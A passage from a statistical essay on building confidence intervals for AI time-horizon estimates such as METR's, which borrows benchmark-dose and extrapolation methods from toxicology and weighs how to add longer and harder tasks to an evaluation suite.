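Resampling whole families keeps the correlations within families and between repeated attempts in the simulated data, without an explicit model of them. A standard error based on independent runs would miss these correlations. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that all runs are independent "certainly wrong", although they add that the fitted curves need not be wrong because of it.

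The interval mostly reflects how much the estimate would change with a different draw of tasks. METR points out that these intervals overstate how much an estimate would vary between runs on the same tasks. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the old suite with new testing software, the estimate changed only from 289 to 270 minutes, although both 95% intervals ran from under two hours to about 21 hours.

METR's published intervals become more lopsided as estimates approach the top of the suite:

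| System | Suite | Estimate | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Current, 228 tasks | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Current | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Previous, 170 tasks | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Current | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9 | 2.3 |
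| Claude Opus 4.6 | Current | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |

"Current" here means the suite that METR used in the first half of 2026.

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show the value of the long tasks METR added between the two measurements. The upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12, while the estimate rose slightly. The problem returned with Opus 4.6, whose upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

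This happens because some resamples leave out most of the failures on hard tasks. Suppose that on the invented test a system passes 59 of the 15-minute tasks, 48 of the one-hour tasks, 26 of the four-hour tasks and seven of the ten 16-hour tasks. The fit gives a horizon of 44 hours. When the evaluator redraws the ten longest tasks, the chance of missing all three failures is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Without those failures, and with the other results unchanged, the horizon would be about 2,600 hours. A 95% interval discards only the top 2.5% of resamples, so draws like this one largely determine the upper limit.

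Resampling whole task families makes draws with no failures more common. If ten tasks belong to four families and all three failures are in the same one, 32% of resamples leave that family out.

The real suite is only a little better off. Cotra counted 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. If METR simply redrew those 19 tasks, about 2.4% of resamples would include at most one of the five it never solved. (The tasks it solved only sometimes also provide some failures, so this is an illustration and not a reconstruction of METR's 66 hours.)

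An evaluator must also decide how to handle resamples in which success does not fall with task length. Dividing by a slope of the wrong sign puts the 50% point below the shortest tasks, which makes a very strong record look like a very weak one. Dropping these resamples makes the upper limit too low. The safest choice is to count them as infinite horizons. The interval then has no upper limit if they make up more than 2.5% of the resamples.

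Resampling doesn't get around the theorem either. Dufour (1994) studied a related problem in econometrics, where weak instruments can leave the quantity of interest in an instrumental-variables regression almost undetermined. The usual symmetric intervals then have zero coverage in the worst case, and the bootstrap cannot fix this, but Dufour found that likelihood-based confidence sets worked in a number of these cases. The bootstrap's limits are clearest with a perfect score, because every resample is also a perfect score, leaving no variation to measure.

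### Credible intervals

A Bayesian evaluator starts with priors for the ability and the slope, multiplies them by the probability of the results, averages over all slopes, and cuts off 2.5% of the resulting distribution for ability at each end. The remaining range is a 95% credible interval. If the model and priors are right, there is a 95% probability that the ability lies in this interval.

For the 64-hour system, an evaluator could combine a flat prior for the slope with either of the two ability priors from the discussion of perfect scores, both centered at 24 hours. The interval is about 16 to 1,500 hours with the deliberately wide prior and about 15 to 80 hours with the narrow trend forecast. The lower limits nearly agree because the test results determine them. The upper limits differ by a factor of almost 20. Both are far below the 115,000 hours from profile likelihood because the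 priors make such long horizons improbable.

Credible intervals are always finite if the prior is a proper distribution. This does not contradict Gleser and Hwang, because a 95% credible interval is not guaranteed to have 95% coverage for every possible system. Coverage can be close to zero for a system whose capability is far beyond the range where the prior puts most of its probability.

A large advantage of credible intervals is that they can include anything the evaluator can model. If twenty earlier systems had slopes between 0.4 and 0.7, a prior for the slope can use that range without forcing the new system's slope to equal the average. The model can also treat human times as uncertain. Jonas Moss lacked the individual timings and had to treat the human times as known, and he says in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that his credible intervals are too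 narrow for this reason.

### How often the intervals are right in small samples

Statisticians have mostly compared these methods on dose-response data. Finney proposed using Fieller's theorem for the median response dose, and early simulations suggested that the Fieller interval had similar coverage to the symmetric interval. In *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data*, Sitter and Wu (1993) compared the two in theory and in a larger simulation study, and found Fieller's intervals generally better.

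There is also a good case for likelihood intervals. Williams showed in 1986 how to construct one for the median effective dose and gave reasons for preferring it to Fieller's interval. In *Interval estimation of the median effective dose for a logistic dose-response curve*, Harris, Hann and colleagues (1999) examined two possible improvements. The first was a Bartlett adjustment, which rescales the likelihood-ratio statistic so that the usual cutoff of 3.84 is more accurate in small samples. The second was a score interval, which needs only the fit at the candidate value, not the best overall fit.

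In *Small Sample LD50 Confidence Intervals Using Saddlepoint Approximations*, Paige and Chapman combined a generalized version of Fieller's theorem with an approximation to the sampling distribution that is more accurate than the normal curve. In their simulations, the new intervals generally did better than the Fieller, likelihood-ratio and score intervals. The new intervals' two-tailed coverage was comparable to that of likelihood-ratio intervals with a Bartlett correction.

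Paige and Chapman also checked one-tailed coverage, which matters more for a safety decision. A 95% interval could miss the true value 5% of the time, with every miss on the same side. If the system's true capability is above the upper limit in all of those misses, the interval is twice as likely to lead to a false clearance as an evaluator would expect from 2.5% in each tail.

The studies by Harris and colleagues and by Paige and Chapman assume the logistic curve. They help in choosing between methods if that curve is right, but they provide no evidence that it holds beyond the longest tasks. Before relying on any of the methods, an evaluator should simulate results on the actual suite, with its families and its few long tasks, for systems with horizons of perhaps 4, 16, 64 and 256 hours. Ideally, some of the results would be generated from a different curve than the one used in the fit.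 The most important number from these simulations is the share of systems whose true horizons exceed their upper limits.

### Putting the choice of curve next to the interval

Every interval described so far depends on one curve and covers only the uncertainty that remains if that curve is right. A narrow interval around one curve can therefore exclude the estimate from another. For example, Moss's exponential trend reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, but the 95% credible interval for the quadratic trend, which fits the past about equally well, ends in March 2032.

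Some other uncertainties are also missing:

| Source of uncertainty | Symmetric, Fieller and profile likelihood (basic versions) | METR's bootstrap | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Yes, if tasks are independent | Yes | Yes, if it models variation among tasks |
| Similar tasks in one family | No | Yes | If modeled |
| Errors in human times | No | No | If modeled |
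| Shape of the curve | No | No | Only among the shapes included |
| Longer tasks of a kind the suite lacks | No | No | Only through assumptions |

The 14% widening that ErnestScribbler found covers only random errors in human times. A shared error would shift a whole interval without widening it.

For the choice of curve, the evaluator can report a range of estimates next to the sampling interval. With Barry's comparison, the entry for Opus 4.6 would be:

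- 50% horizon with the logistic curve: 12 hours
- 95% sampling interval with that curve: 5.3 to 66 hours
- Range of estimates from other reasonable curves: about 8 to 12 hours

The second range is a spread among refits, not a confidence interval, so the evaluator should report it separately from the first and without a percentage. Although the range is narrow, the curve could still matter a lot for the upper limit, because 66 hours is on a part of the logistic curve that has not been checked against any task.

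Repeating the whole interval calculation for each curve and publishing the limits separately would be better. Barry did not publish intervals for the alternative curves. METR already runs about 300,000 logistic fits to reproduce its results, mostly for the bootstrap, so adding a Weibull and a probit curve would require several hundred thousand more. The extra fits would take computing time, but little compared with the time needed to write and time one more 16-hour task.

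### Which interval to use

An evaluator should calculate *g* first, because it shows how much the choice of method matters. If *g* is below about 0.1 and the tasks are independent, any of the methods is adequate, and the symmetric interval is the easiest to explain. Above that, profile likelihood is the best default because it needs no normal approximation for the coefficients and gives no upper limit when the results don't support one. The symmetric interval is a poor choice for any system near or beyond the longest tasks, even as a quick approximation, because its lower limit can also be far too low.

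On a suite with task families and repeated attempts, like METR's, the basic likelihood interval is too narrow. The best option is probably to combine a bootstrap over families with the general version of Fieller's formula. The evaluator records the intercept and slope from each refit, instead of their ratio, and uses the variances and covariance of the recorded values in the formula. The intercept and slope are usually much more stable than their ratio when a resample leaves out hard failures. Separation can still make the estimates infinite in a few refits, so the refits need a small penalty such as Firth's. A percentile bootstrap like METR's is still reasonable for systems whose estimates fall in the middle of the suite's range, where its results are easy to interpret.

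Checking whether two systems' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises both estimates. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models, and Thomas Kwa wrote in a later note for METR that the error bars on comparisons are therefore somewhat smaller. The evaluator should draw the same task families and tasks for both systems in each resample, and report the interval for the ratio of their horizons.

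If *g* is 1 or more, the evaluator should publish a lower limit and state that the test provides no upper one. For a perfect score, the exact bound on the hardest tasks is easier to defend. In both cases, credible intervals from a wide and a narrow prior can still help decision-makers. METR's notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable is cruder, but it prevents misreading better than a finite upper limit that depends on a few lucky resamples.

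## What dose-response risk assessment does about extrapolation

An evaluator can stop at reporting that a test sets no upper limit on a system's ability. Regulators of toxic chemicals usually have to set an allowed dose, even if nobody has measured its effects. Toxicologists have a standard procedure for this that separates what the data support from what somebody decided, though it doesn't make the extrapolation accurate.

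### High doses, low risks

Regulators often want to know the dose at which a chemical would give cancer to one person in a million. An experimenter would need three million animals of a strain that never gets tumors spontaneously to expect three tumors at that rate. *Saccharin Risks*, a chapter of a 1977 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, puts the practical size of a cancer test at about 100 animals. Experimenters therefore choose doses high enough to cause cancer in at least 10% of the animals. For the sweetener saccharin, they fed rats the equivalent of 800 diet drinks a day.

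Many curves fit results at such doses equally well. In *Technologies for Determining Cancer Risks From the Environment* (1981), the same office compared three, scaled so that a dose of 1 causes tumors in half of the animals. At a quarter of that dose, all three predict tumors in 16% of animals, and at one sixteenth they predict 2 to 4%. At one ten-thousandth, the one-hit curve predicts 0.007% and the log-normal curve 0.0000001%, which is 70,000 times lower. (The one-hit curve assumes that a single molecular event can start a tumor, and it is almost a straight line at low doses. The log-normal curve is a probit curve on the logarithm of dose.)

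The US National Research Council's *Saccharin* (1978) estimated the sweetener's risks to people, and the predicted number of tumors at low doses varied by six orders of magnitude depending on the method of extrapolation. A later committee reviewed the result in the National Academies' *Scientific Limitations to Extrapolating Data on Cancer Risk from Animals to Humans*.

A much larger experiment gave only limited help with extrapolation. In the ED01 study, a US government laboratory gave the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene to about 24,000 female mice. ED01 stands for the effective dose for a 1% response, the lowest response the study aimed to measure. Liver tumors increased almost in proportion to the dose, but bladder tumors stayed rare up to 60 parts per million and then increased steeply.

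The Office of Technology Assessment reports that a statistician named Carlborg fitted two curves to the liver results. The dose estimated to carry a one-in-a-million risk was 100 times higher with the Weibull curve than with the one-hit curve. Carlborg preferred the Weibull because it fitted better, but David Gaylor replied that several other curves fitted about as well and gave very different risks below 30 parts per million. The extra mice had lowered the smallest measurable response from about 10% to about 1%, but regulators were asking about a risk 10,000 times smaller than 1%.

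### The benchmark dose

Early on, some statisticians chose a rule for extrapolating and admitted that it was arbitrary. Mantel and Bryan (1961) defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million and extrapolated down to it with a probit curve. They chose a very shallow slope, one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose, so that the predicted risk would fall slowly as the dose decreased. With this slope, the dose predicted to carry a one-in-a-million risk is about 3,000 times lower than the dose that produces a 10% response.

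Kenny Crump proposed the benchmark dose method in 1984, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) now uses it for the first half of a two-step process. The first step finds a point of departure, a dose in or near the observed range, and the second extrapolates from it. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Software* page says that the point of departure generally corresponds to an effect in 1 to 10% of subjects. The agency's current instructions for finding it are in EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012). In outline, an assessor does the following:

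1. Choose a response level near the bottom of the observed range, often 10% extra risk. If *P*(*d*) is the chance of a tumor at dose *d*, the extra risk is (*P*(*d*) − *P*(0))/(1 − *P*(0)), the share of otherwise tumor-free animals that the dose affects.
2. Fit several curves and read off the dose at which each one reaches that level. This is the benchmark dose.
3. Calculate the lower 95% confidence limit of the benchmark dose.
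4. Choose one of these limits, or combine the curves and calculate a single limit, to get the point of departure.
5. Go from there to an allowed dose by a rule declared in advance.

Suppose tumors develop in 0 of 40 untreated rats, 6 of 40 rats given 10 milligrams of a chemical per kilogram of body weight per day, and 24 of 40 rats given 40 milligrams. Three common curves pass exactly through these results. All doses in the table are in the same units.

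| Curve | Dose at 10% extra risk | Lower 95% limit of that dose | Dose at one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 7.1 | 2.6 | 0.0007 |
| Log-logistic | 7.4 | 3.2 | 0.004 |
| Log-probit | 7.7 | 3.6 | 0.18 |

The benchmark doses agree to within 9%, and their lower limits to within a factor of 1.4, but the one-in-a-million doses differ by a factor of almost 300. An assessor who stops at 10% therefore gets a number that hardly depends on the choice of curve. A cautious assessor would take the smallest of the lower limits, 2.6 milligrams, as the point of departure.

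Using the lower limit also fixes a bad incentive in the older method. Toxicologists used to start from the highest tested dose with no statistically significant effect. If the company had used ten rats per group instead of 40, it might have seen one or two tumors at 10 milligrams, too few to be significant, and could have called 10 milligrams a dose without observed effects. A small, poor study tended to produce a higher allowed dose. With the benchmark method, a smaller study generally has a wider confidence interval and a lower point of departure, so companies have a reason to run better studies.

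### Averaging the curves

Assessors also have to decide what to do when the curves give different estimates. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) recommended model averaging as its preferred method in *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (2017), and in 2022 it moved to a Bayesian version. In that version, the assessor gives each curve a prior weight and adjusts it according to how probable the results are under that curve. The assessor then uses the adjusted weights to average the curves' predictions and finds the benchmark dose from the average. The lower limit of this dose is a candidate for the point of departure, which EFSA calls the reference point. EFSA also asks for the upper limit, because the ratio of the two limits shows how uncertain the benchmark dose is.

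Averaging works well near the data. For the invented rats, equal weights would be reasonable, and the averaged benchmark dose would be between 7.1 and 7.7 milligrams. Averaging is much less useful at a risk of one in a million. With equal weights, the averaged risk reaches that level at about 0.0015 milligrams, and the Weibull curve contributes over 90% of it. The assessor has in effect chosen the most pessimistic curve and given it a third of the weight. The weights come from results at 10 and 40 milligrams, so they give no information about which curve is right at a thousandth of a milligram.

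The Bayesian version can also give more stable intervals when a test is small. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) reanalysed a small study whose design provided little information. The bootstrap intervals for the benchmark dose depended heavily on the number of resamples, while the Bayesian intervals were stable. METR's bootstrap has a similar weakness for the strongest systems. However, an interval stabilized by a prior can still be wrong.

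### A straight line or a factor

The fifth step is where the procedure stops relying on the study. For a carcinogen that may have no safe dose, the usual rule is a straight line from the point of departure to zero. The allowed dose for a one-in-a-million risk is then

$$2.6 \times \frac{0.000001}{0.1} = 0.000026 \text{ milligrams}$$

which is the point of departure divided by 100,000. This is about 25 times lower than the Weibull curve's figure, the lowest in the table.

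When toxicologists expect an effect to disappear below some dose, they divide the point of departure by uncertainty factors, conventionally 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. Together these would give 0.026 milligrams, a thousand times more than the straight line allows. Both rules use the same rat experiment, and assessors choose between them according to what they know about how the chemical causes harm.

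There is a real argument for the straight line. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) showed that if a chemical adds to a process that is already causing cancers, the response is linear at low doses under almost any model. To see why, suppose the existing causes are equivalent to a background dose *d*₀. A small extra dose *d* then raises the risk by

$$P(d_0+d)-P(d_0) \approx d\,P'(d_0)$$

which is proportional to *d* whenever the curve is smooth and rising at *d*₀. The curve might be almost flat near a true dose of zero, but nobody is at zero. The argument does depend on the chemical acting through the existing process.

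A National Research Council panel found only six chemicals for which it could compare animal-based predictions with human cancer rates. The predictions were about right for three and too high for the others, by factors of about 10, 50 and 500. That is encouraging for a rule meant to err on the side of safety, but six chemicals are few. The National Academies committee that reviewed the saccharin estimates also described a case in which the line could understate the risk at lower doses. If a study's only dose was so high that the response had already leveled off, a line drawn from that result to zero would be too shallow.

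When EPA's cancer group replaced its first linear model in 1980, it acknowledged that there was "no really solid scientific basis for any mathematical extrapolation model" at such low doses. The uncertainty factors have no firmer basis, and another National Academies report says that they rest on "untested assumptions". Assessors can sometimes replace a conventional factor with one based on evidence. *A data-derived safety (uncertainty) factor for the intense sweetener, saccharin* (Renwick, 1993) used the large body of animal data to arrive at an overall factor of 50, including 10 for the severity of the effect.

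A fixed rule at least gives repeatable answers. Farmer, Kodell and Gaylor (1982), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Tumor Probabilities from a Mouse Bioassay*, applied one linear rule to six replicates of an experiment with 2-acetylaminofluorene. The resulting one-in-a-million doses differed by only a factor of two, although Carlborg's two curves for the same chemical had differed by a factor of 100. The agreement among the replicates shows that the rule gives repeatable results, not that toxicologists knew the dose to within a factor of two.

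Some critics wanted regulators to stop producing such numbers. The committee that reviewed the saccharin estimates thought EPA's figures could be wrong by five or six orders of magnitude and that the agency should abandon or greatly modify its practice. It wanted animal tests used to compare the potency of chemicals, and human risk estimated only where there were good data on people. Freedman and Zeisel (1988), in *From Mouse-to-Man*, also stressed how much low-dose risk estimates depend on the choice of model. Industry representatives objected more narrowly to starting the line from a confidence limit. They wanted assessors to make their best estimate first and add any safety factor afterwards, so that readers could see both.

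### What an evaluator can copy

The separation between the fourth and fifth steps is the most useful part to copy. A time horizon of 64 hours from a test whose longest tasks take 16 hours combines a measurement with an extrapolation, and the reader can't tell how much comes from each. A toxicologist would report the result near 16 hours, then state the rule for extrapolating further and who chose it. People who disagree about the rule could still agree on that result. This also addresses the industry's complaint, because a reader who dislikes the safety factor can remove it.

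Whether regulators need the right model depends on how they will use the estimate. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that regulators who ban every carcinogen need no extrapolation, and that those who rank chemicals can use any model as long as they use it consistently. They need the right model only if they want the actual size of a risk. Comparing an AI system with a safety threshold in hours also requires an actual value, so it needs the right model too.

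The arithmetic of the fifth step is harder to copy. The toxicologist's line runs between two known points, the point of departure and a dose of zero, where the extra risk is zero by definition. Gaylor and Kodell's name for their version of the method, "linear interpolation", is therefore accurate. As long as risk never falls when the dose increases, the extra risk at any smaller dose must lie between zero and the risk at the point of departure, so the line's error is limited, though it can still be large.

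A capability estimate beyond the test's longest task has a known point on only one side. Success rates on 100-hour tasks are presumably no higher than on 16-hour tasks, but there is no task length at which success has to reach zero, or even 50%. In dose-response work, a result with no events can still limit the risk at lower doses. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that if none of 100 rats gets a tumor, the excess risk at that dose is at most 4.5%, with 95% confidence. If people get a thousandth of the dose and are as sensitive as rats, a straight line to zero excess risk at zero dose gives fewer than 10,000 cases in the US population. But if an AI system fails none of 100 tasks, the evaluator has no upper limit on its ability.

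The cautious direction is reversed too. Toxicologists take the lower limit of a dose and then divide it, and both steps make the allowed dose safer. An evaluator who took the lower limit of a time horizon and divided it by ten would almost guarantee a false clearance. To guard against that error, the evaluator has to take an upper limit and multiply it, which moves the estimate further from the data.

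One capability question requires extrapolating in the same direction as toxicology does, namely how short a task must be for a system to fail only once in a thousand attempts. Failures correspond to tumors and task length to dose. Even here, a straight line to zero can underestimate the risk. Suppose a system fails 10% of one-hour tasks. The straight line puts the 0.1% failure rate at 36 seconds. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, which was typical in METR's original paper, puts it at 16 seconds, because failures become rarer more slowly than tasks become shorter. Toxicologists call such a curve supralinear and have rarely seen a genuine one in animal tests, but the standard fit for AI systems usually produces one. AI systems also sometimes fail trivial tasks, so the failure rate may not go to zero at all.

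Evaluators also lack a mechanism comparable to the one behind the straight line. SCOPE, an international scientific committee on environmental problems, concluded that the justification for any of these curves ultimately depends on how cancers develop. There are theories of why agents fail on long tasks, but evaluators cannot use horizon curves to distinguish between them.

Even a good dose-response curve from animals may not apply to people, as happened with saccharin. According to OEHHA, California's environmental health agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1999 that saccharin causes bladder tumors in rats by a mechanism that does not apply to people, whose urine has a different composition. The 1978 estimates differed by six orders of magnitude, but even that range did not cover this possibility, because all of them assumed that the rat results carried over.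 Extrapolating from a capability test relies on a similar assumption, that long, self-contained tasks with automatic scoring resemble the long projects people worry about, and extending the curve more carefully won't help if they don't.

### A point of departure for capability

A capability point of departure could be the longest task length at which the test measures success directly, reported with the success rate. If the evaluator requires ten independent tasks at that length, the point of departure on the invented test of 150 tasks is 16 hours. For a system that passes seven of the ten, the evaluator would report "16 hours, 7 of 10 passed" as the measured result, then multiply the 16 hours by a declared factor to get a length that the system's 50% horizon is unlikely to exceed.

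Ten is the customary factor in toxicology, and it would give 160 hours here. To see whether ten is enough, an evaluator can use Mantel and Bryan's method in the opposite direction: start from the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate, *p*ᵤ, and assume a deliberately shallow slope *b*. The factor is then

$$F = 2^{\,\ln[p_u/(1-p_u)]/b}$$

The table uses a slope of 0.4 per doubling, about as shallow as the one METR's standard fit gave Claude Opus 4.6.

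| 16-hour tasks passed | Upper limit on success rate | Factor | Upper limit on 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 61% | 2.1 | 34 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 78% | 8.8 | 140 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91% | 58 | 930 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 99.5% | about 9,000 | about 150,000 hours |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | None | None |

A factor of ten is enough for a system that passes half of the longest tasks, but that system's estimate is still inside the test's range, where evaluators need the factor least. For a system that passes seven of them, ten is far too small, and for a perfect score no factor is large enough. A fixed factor should therefore come with a maximum score, above which the evaluator gives no upper figure.

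Testing more tasks of the same length would reduce the factor considerably. It would fall from 58 to 23 if a system passed 14 of 20 independent 16-hour tasks, and to about 8.5 if it passed 70 of 100. A developer who wanted a lower upper limit would therefore have a reason to pay for more long tasks, just as a chemical company has a reason to pay for more rats. But even 100 tasks of 16 hours would provide no evidence about the slope beyond 16 hours. The slope of 0.4 is a policy choice, and a system whose success rate fell more slowly could exceed the limit.

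Evaluators have one advantage over toxicologists, who could check their predictions against human data for only a handful of chemicals. Once somebody has written and timed longer tasks, an evaluator can run an old system on them and see whether its horizon was below the declared limit. METR's January 2026 revision of its suite was a mild version of this check, and the horizons of GPT-5 and o3 rose by far less than a factor of ten. But those systems were already within the old suite's range, so the changes are little help in estimating how large a factor a system beyond the range would need. A record of checks on systems that were beyond an earlier test's range would be a much better basis for the factor than the customary ten.

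## Extending the range with harder items and links to other tests

A declared safety factor is a stopgap until someone writes harder tasks. On the invented test of 150 tasks, the estimate for a system with a 64-hour horizon has a 95% uncertainty factor of about 11, so the symmetric interval runs from the estimate divided by 11 to 11 times the estimate. Adding ten 64-hour tasks would cut the factor to about 4, while adding sixty more 15-minute tasks would cut it only to about 9.5.

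The table compares these with other additions. It includes Fieller's interval, which is safer than the symmetric interval near the edge of a test, and the human time needed to get four successful timings of each new task.

| Tasks added | Human hours | 95% uncertainty factor | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 | 14 to 140,000 hours |
| 60 of 15 minutes | 60 | 9.5 | 15 to 14,000 hours |
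| 10 of 16 hours | 640 | 6.8 | 18 to 6,300 hours |
| 40 of 16 hours | 2,560 | 3.9 | 24 to 890 hours |
| 10 of 64 hours | 2,560 | 4.1 | 22 to 700 hours |
| 10 of 256 hours | 10,240 | 3.4 | 24 to 400 hours |

Ten 64-hour tasks bring the upper limit down from 70 working years to about four months. But the successful timings alone would take slightly more time than all the human attempts behind METR's original paper, and failed attempts would add to that. Timing ten 256-hour tasks would take about five working years.

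The 64-hour tasks are the better use of the 2,560 hours because they measure success at the length where the estimate falls. An evaluator could spend the same hours timing forty 16-hour tasks and get almost the same precision, but only if the curve keeps its shape between 16 and 64 hours, which those tasks couldn't test.

### Where to place new tasks

The table also shows that the best length for new tasks can be well above the system's horizon. A standard result for the logistic curve is that an evaluator can estimate the ability and the slope together most precisely when the system succeeds about 82% of the time on half of the tasks and about 18% of the time on the other half.

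To see why, suppose there are *n* tasks, half of them at log-odds of success *x* and half at −*x*. The two groups are symmetrical around the system's ability, so errors in the ability and in the slope are uncorrelated. The information about the ability is *n b*² *p*(1 − *p*), and the information about the slope is *n* (*x*/*b*)² *p*(1 − *p*). Their product is

$$n^2\,\big[x\,p(1-p)\big]^2$$

If *x* is small, all the tasks have nearly the same difficulty and cannot show how fast success falls. If *x* is large, the results are too predictable. The product is largest when

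$$x\,(2p-1) = 1$$

which gives *x* = 1.54 and success rates of 82% and 18%. For a 64-hour system with a slope of 0.5 per doubling, the corresponding tasks take people 7.5 hours and 540 hours.

An evaluator who cares only about the 50% horizon should put new tasks nearer to it. A task with an 18% or 82% chance of success carries 58% as much information about ability as one with an even chance (0.145 against 0.25). The invented test is a special case because it already has 140 tasks that are easy for the 64-hour system. New tasks on the hard side balance them, which is why 256-hour tasks, with a 27% success rate, do better in the table than 64-hour tasks.

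A practical suite has tasks at several lengths, with extra ones above the horizon of the best current system. With only the two ideal lengths, the evaluator could not tell if the curve was wrong, because a two-parameter curve always fits two success rates perfectly. The ideal lengths also can't be known in advance, because they depend on the ability and slope that the evaluator is trying to estimate.

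### METR's longer tasks

METR extended its test's range with harder tasks in the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

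A work week, or about 40 hours, is longer than any task in METR's previous suite. It is also a loose check on two earlier forecasts. In January, Cotra put the 80th percentile for the end of the year at around 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses, and doubted that METR could write enough new tasks to measure it. The January forecast looks better so far, although the new suite is different and the year isn't over.

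Rapid growth limits how long new tasks stay useful. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the slope is 0.5, tasks that today's best system passes 18% of the time will be passed 50% of the time by the best system in 11 months, and 82% of the time by the best system 11 months after that. Timing four people on a task of several hundred hours could take up a good part of that period.

This probably explains why, as Faisal reports, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Using estimates is reasonable if their errors are independent. Suppose the lengths of the ten 64-hour tasks added to the invented test are estimates, with as much random error as Barry found in experts' estimates for METR's earlier suite. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty factor rises only from 4.1 to 4.3.

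A shared error is much more damaging. If the experts' time estimates for all ten tasks were double the true values, the system would pass about six of them instead of five, and the fitted horizon would rise from 64 hours to about 108. Adding more tasks rated by the same experts would not fix this, but timing people on even two or three of the longest tasks would at least give some warning of a large shared error.

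Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with any horizon, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. For example, an evaluator could plot success rates against rated length and check whether they fall as steeply across the new tasks as across the old ones. A flat stretch could mean that the ratings are wrong or that longer tasks are no harder for AI systems, and the evaluator could not tell which from the plot alone.

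### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also covers tasks that a program cannot easily score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar." But this is a change between two verbal grades on one kind of task. The suite has few judgment tasks, and Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish.

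These results show that adding longer tasks has limited value for measuring the time horizon. The easiest long tasks to add are those that can be scored automatically, such as reproducing an existing program and passing its tests. Cotra points out that AI agents are unusually good at this kind of work. By March 2026 they had written a browser and a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra estimated their horizon on such extremely well-specified tasks at over 100 hours, compared with about 12 hours on METR's suite.

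A suite that gets its long tasks mainly from this source would have a different mix of task types among its longest tasks than among its mid-length ones. The fitted curve would then fall too slowly, because the longest tasks would be easier for AI systems than ordinary tasks of the same length. If the suite instead added only judgment tasks at the top, the curve would fall too fast, because those tasks are harder for AI systems than ordinary tasks of the same length. The evaluator should try to keep the mix of task types the same at every length, or fit each type separately.

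### When a long task is several short ones

Even with perfect timings and a steady mix of tasks, a scale based on one person's working time may stop measuring difficulty. METR counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one problem. It wants tasks whose steps depend on each other, like debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem.

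Cotra argues that such tasks become rarer as length increases. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has recognisable parts, but the person working on one of them keeps having to change the others. A month of software work usually divides into pieces that different people can do, and a project that takes several working years nearly always should be divided. Very few tasks seem to be year-long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a one-hour task. (Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year spent on one hard conjecture might be an exception.)

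If long projects are just collections of shorter tasks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with one AI agent dividing up the work and others doing the parts. The success rate would then level off above 50% as tasks got longer. The fitted horizon would be infinite, even though the system would still fail at an 80-hour task if it couldn't find a way to approach it.

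How well this works depends heavily on whether agents can detect failures. Suppose a 160-hour project consists of four 40-hour parts, and a system has a 50% chance of completing each. With one attempt per part, it completes the project 6% of the time. If somebody can check each part and allow up to three independent attempts, the chance rises to 59%. The system's measured horizon would therefore be far below 160 hours with single attempts but above 160 hours with checking and retries.

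Retries would help less in practice because, in METR's data, a system tends to either always pass or always fail a given task. Cotra expects that the extreme version of dividing up a project probably won't fully work, since people on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, and splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

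One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need. By this measure, a thousand separate maths problems would take about an hour, while a conjecture that only one person at a time can usefully work on would still take close to a year. This seems to better capture what makes long work hard, but it would be even harder to measure, because evaluators would have to hire and organise whole teams to time a task. For a suite with month-long tasks, a cheaper first step is to have experts record how each task could be divided, and then to report success separately for the tasks that don't divide easily.

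### Putting two tests on one scale

An evaluator can also extend a test by linking it to a harder one. School testers do this to report fourth-grade and fifth-grade scores on the same scale. When the two tests are fitted separately, each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the tests must share some questions or some pupils.

Suppose the two tests share twenty questions. The testers fit each test separately and compare the two sets of difficulty estimates for the shared questions. The ratio of the sets' spreads converts one test's unit into the other's, and the difference between their averages, after this conversion, gives the shift between the scales. If the tests share pupils instead, the testers compare ability estimates in the same way. They can also fit both tests together, which gives a common scale directly.

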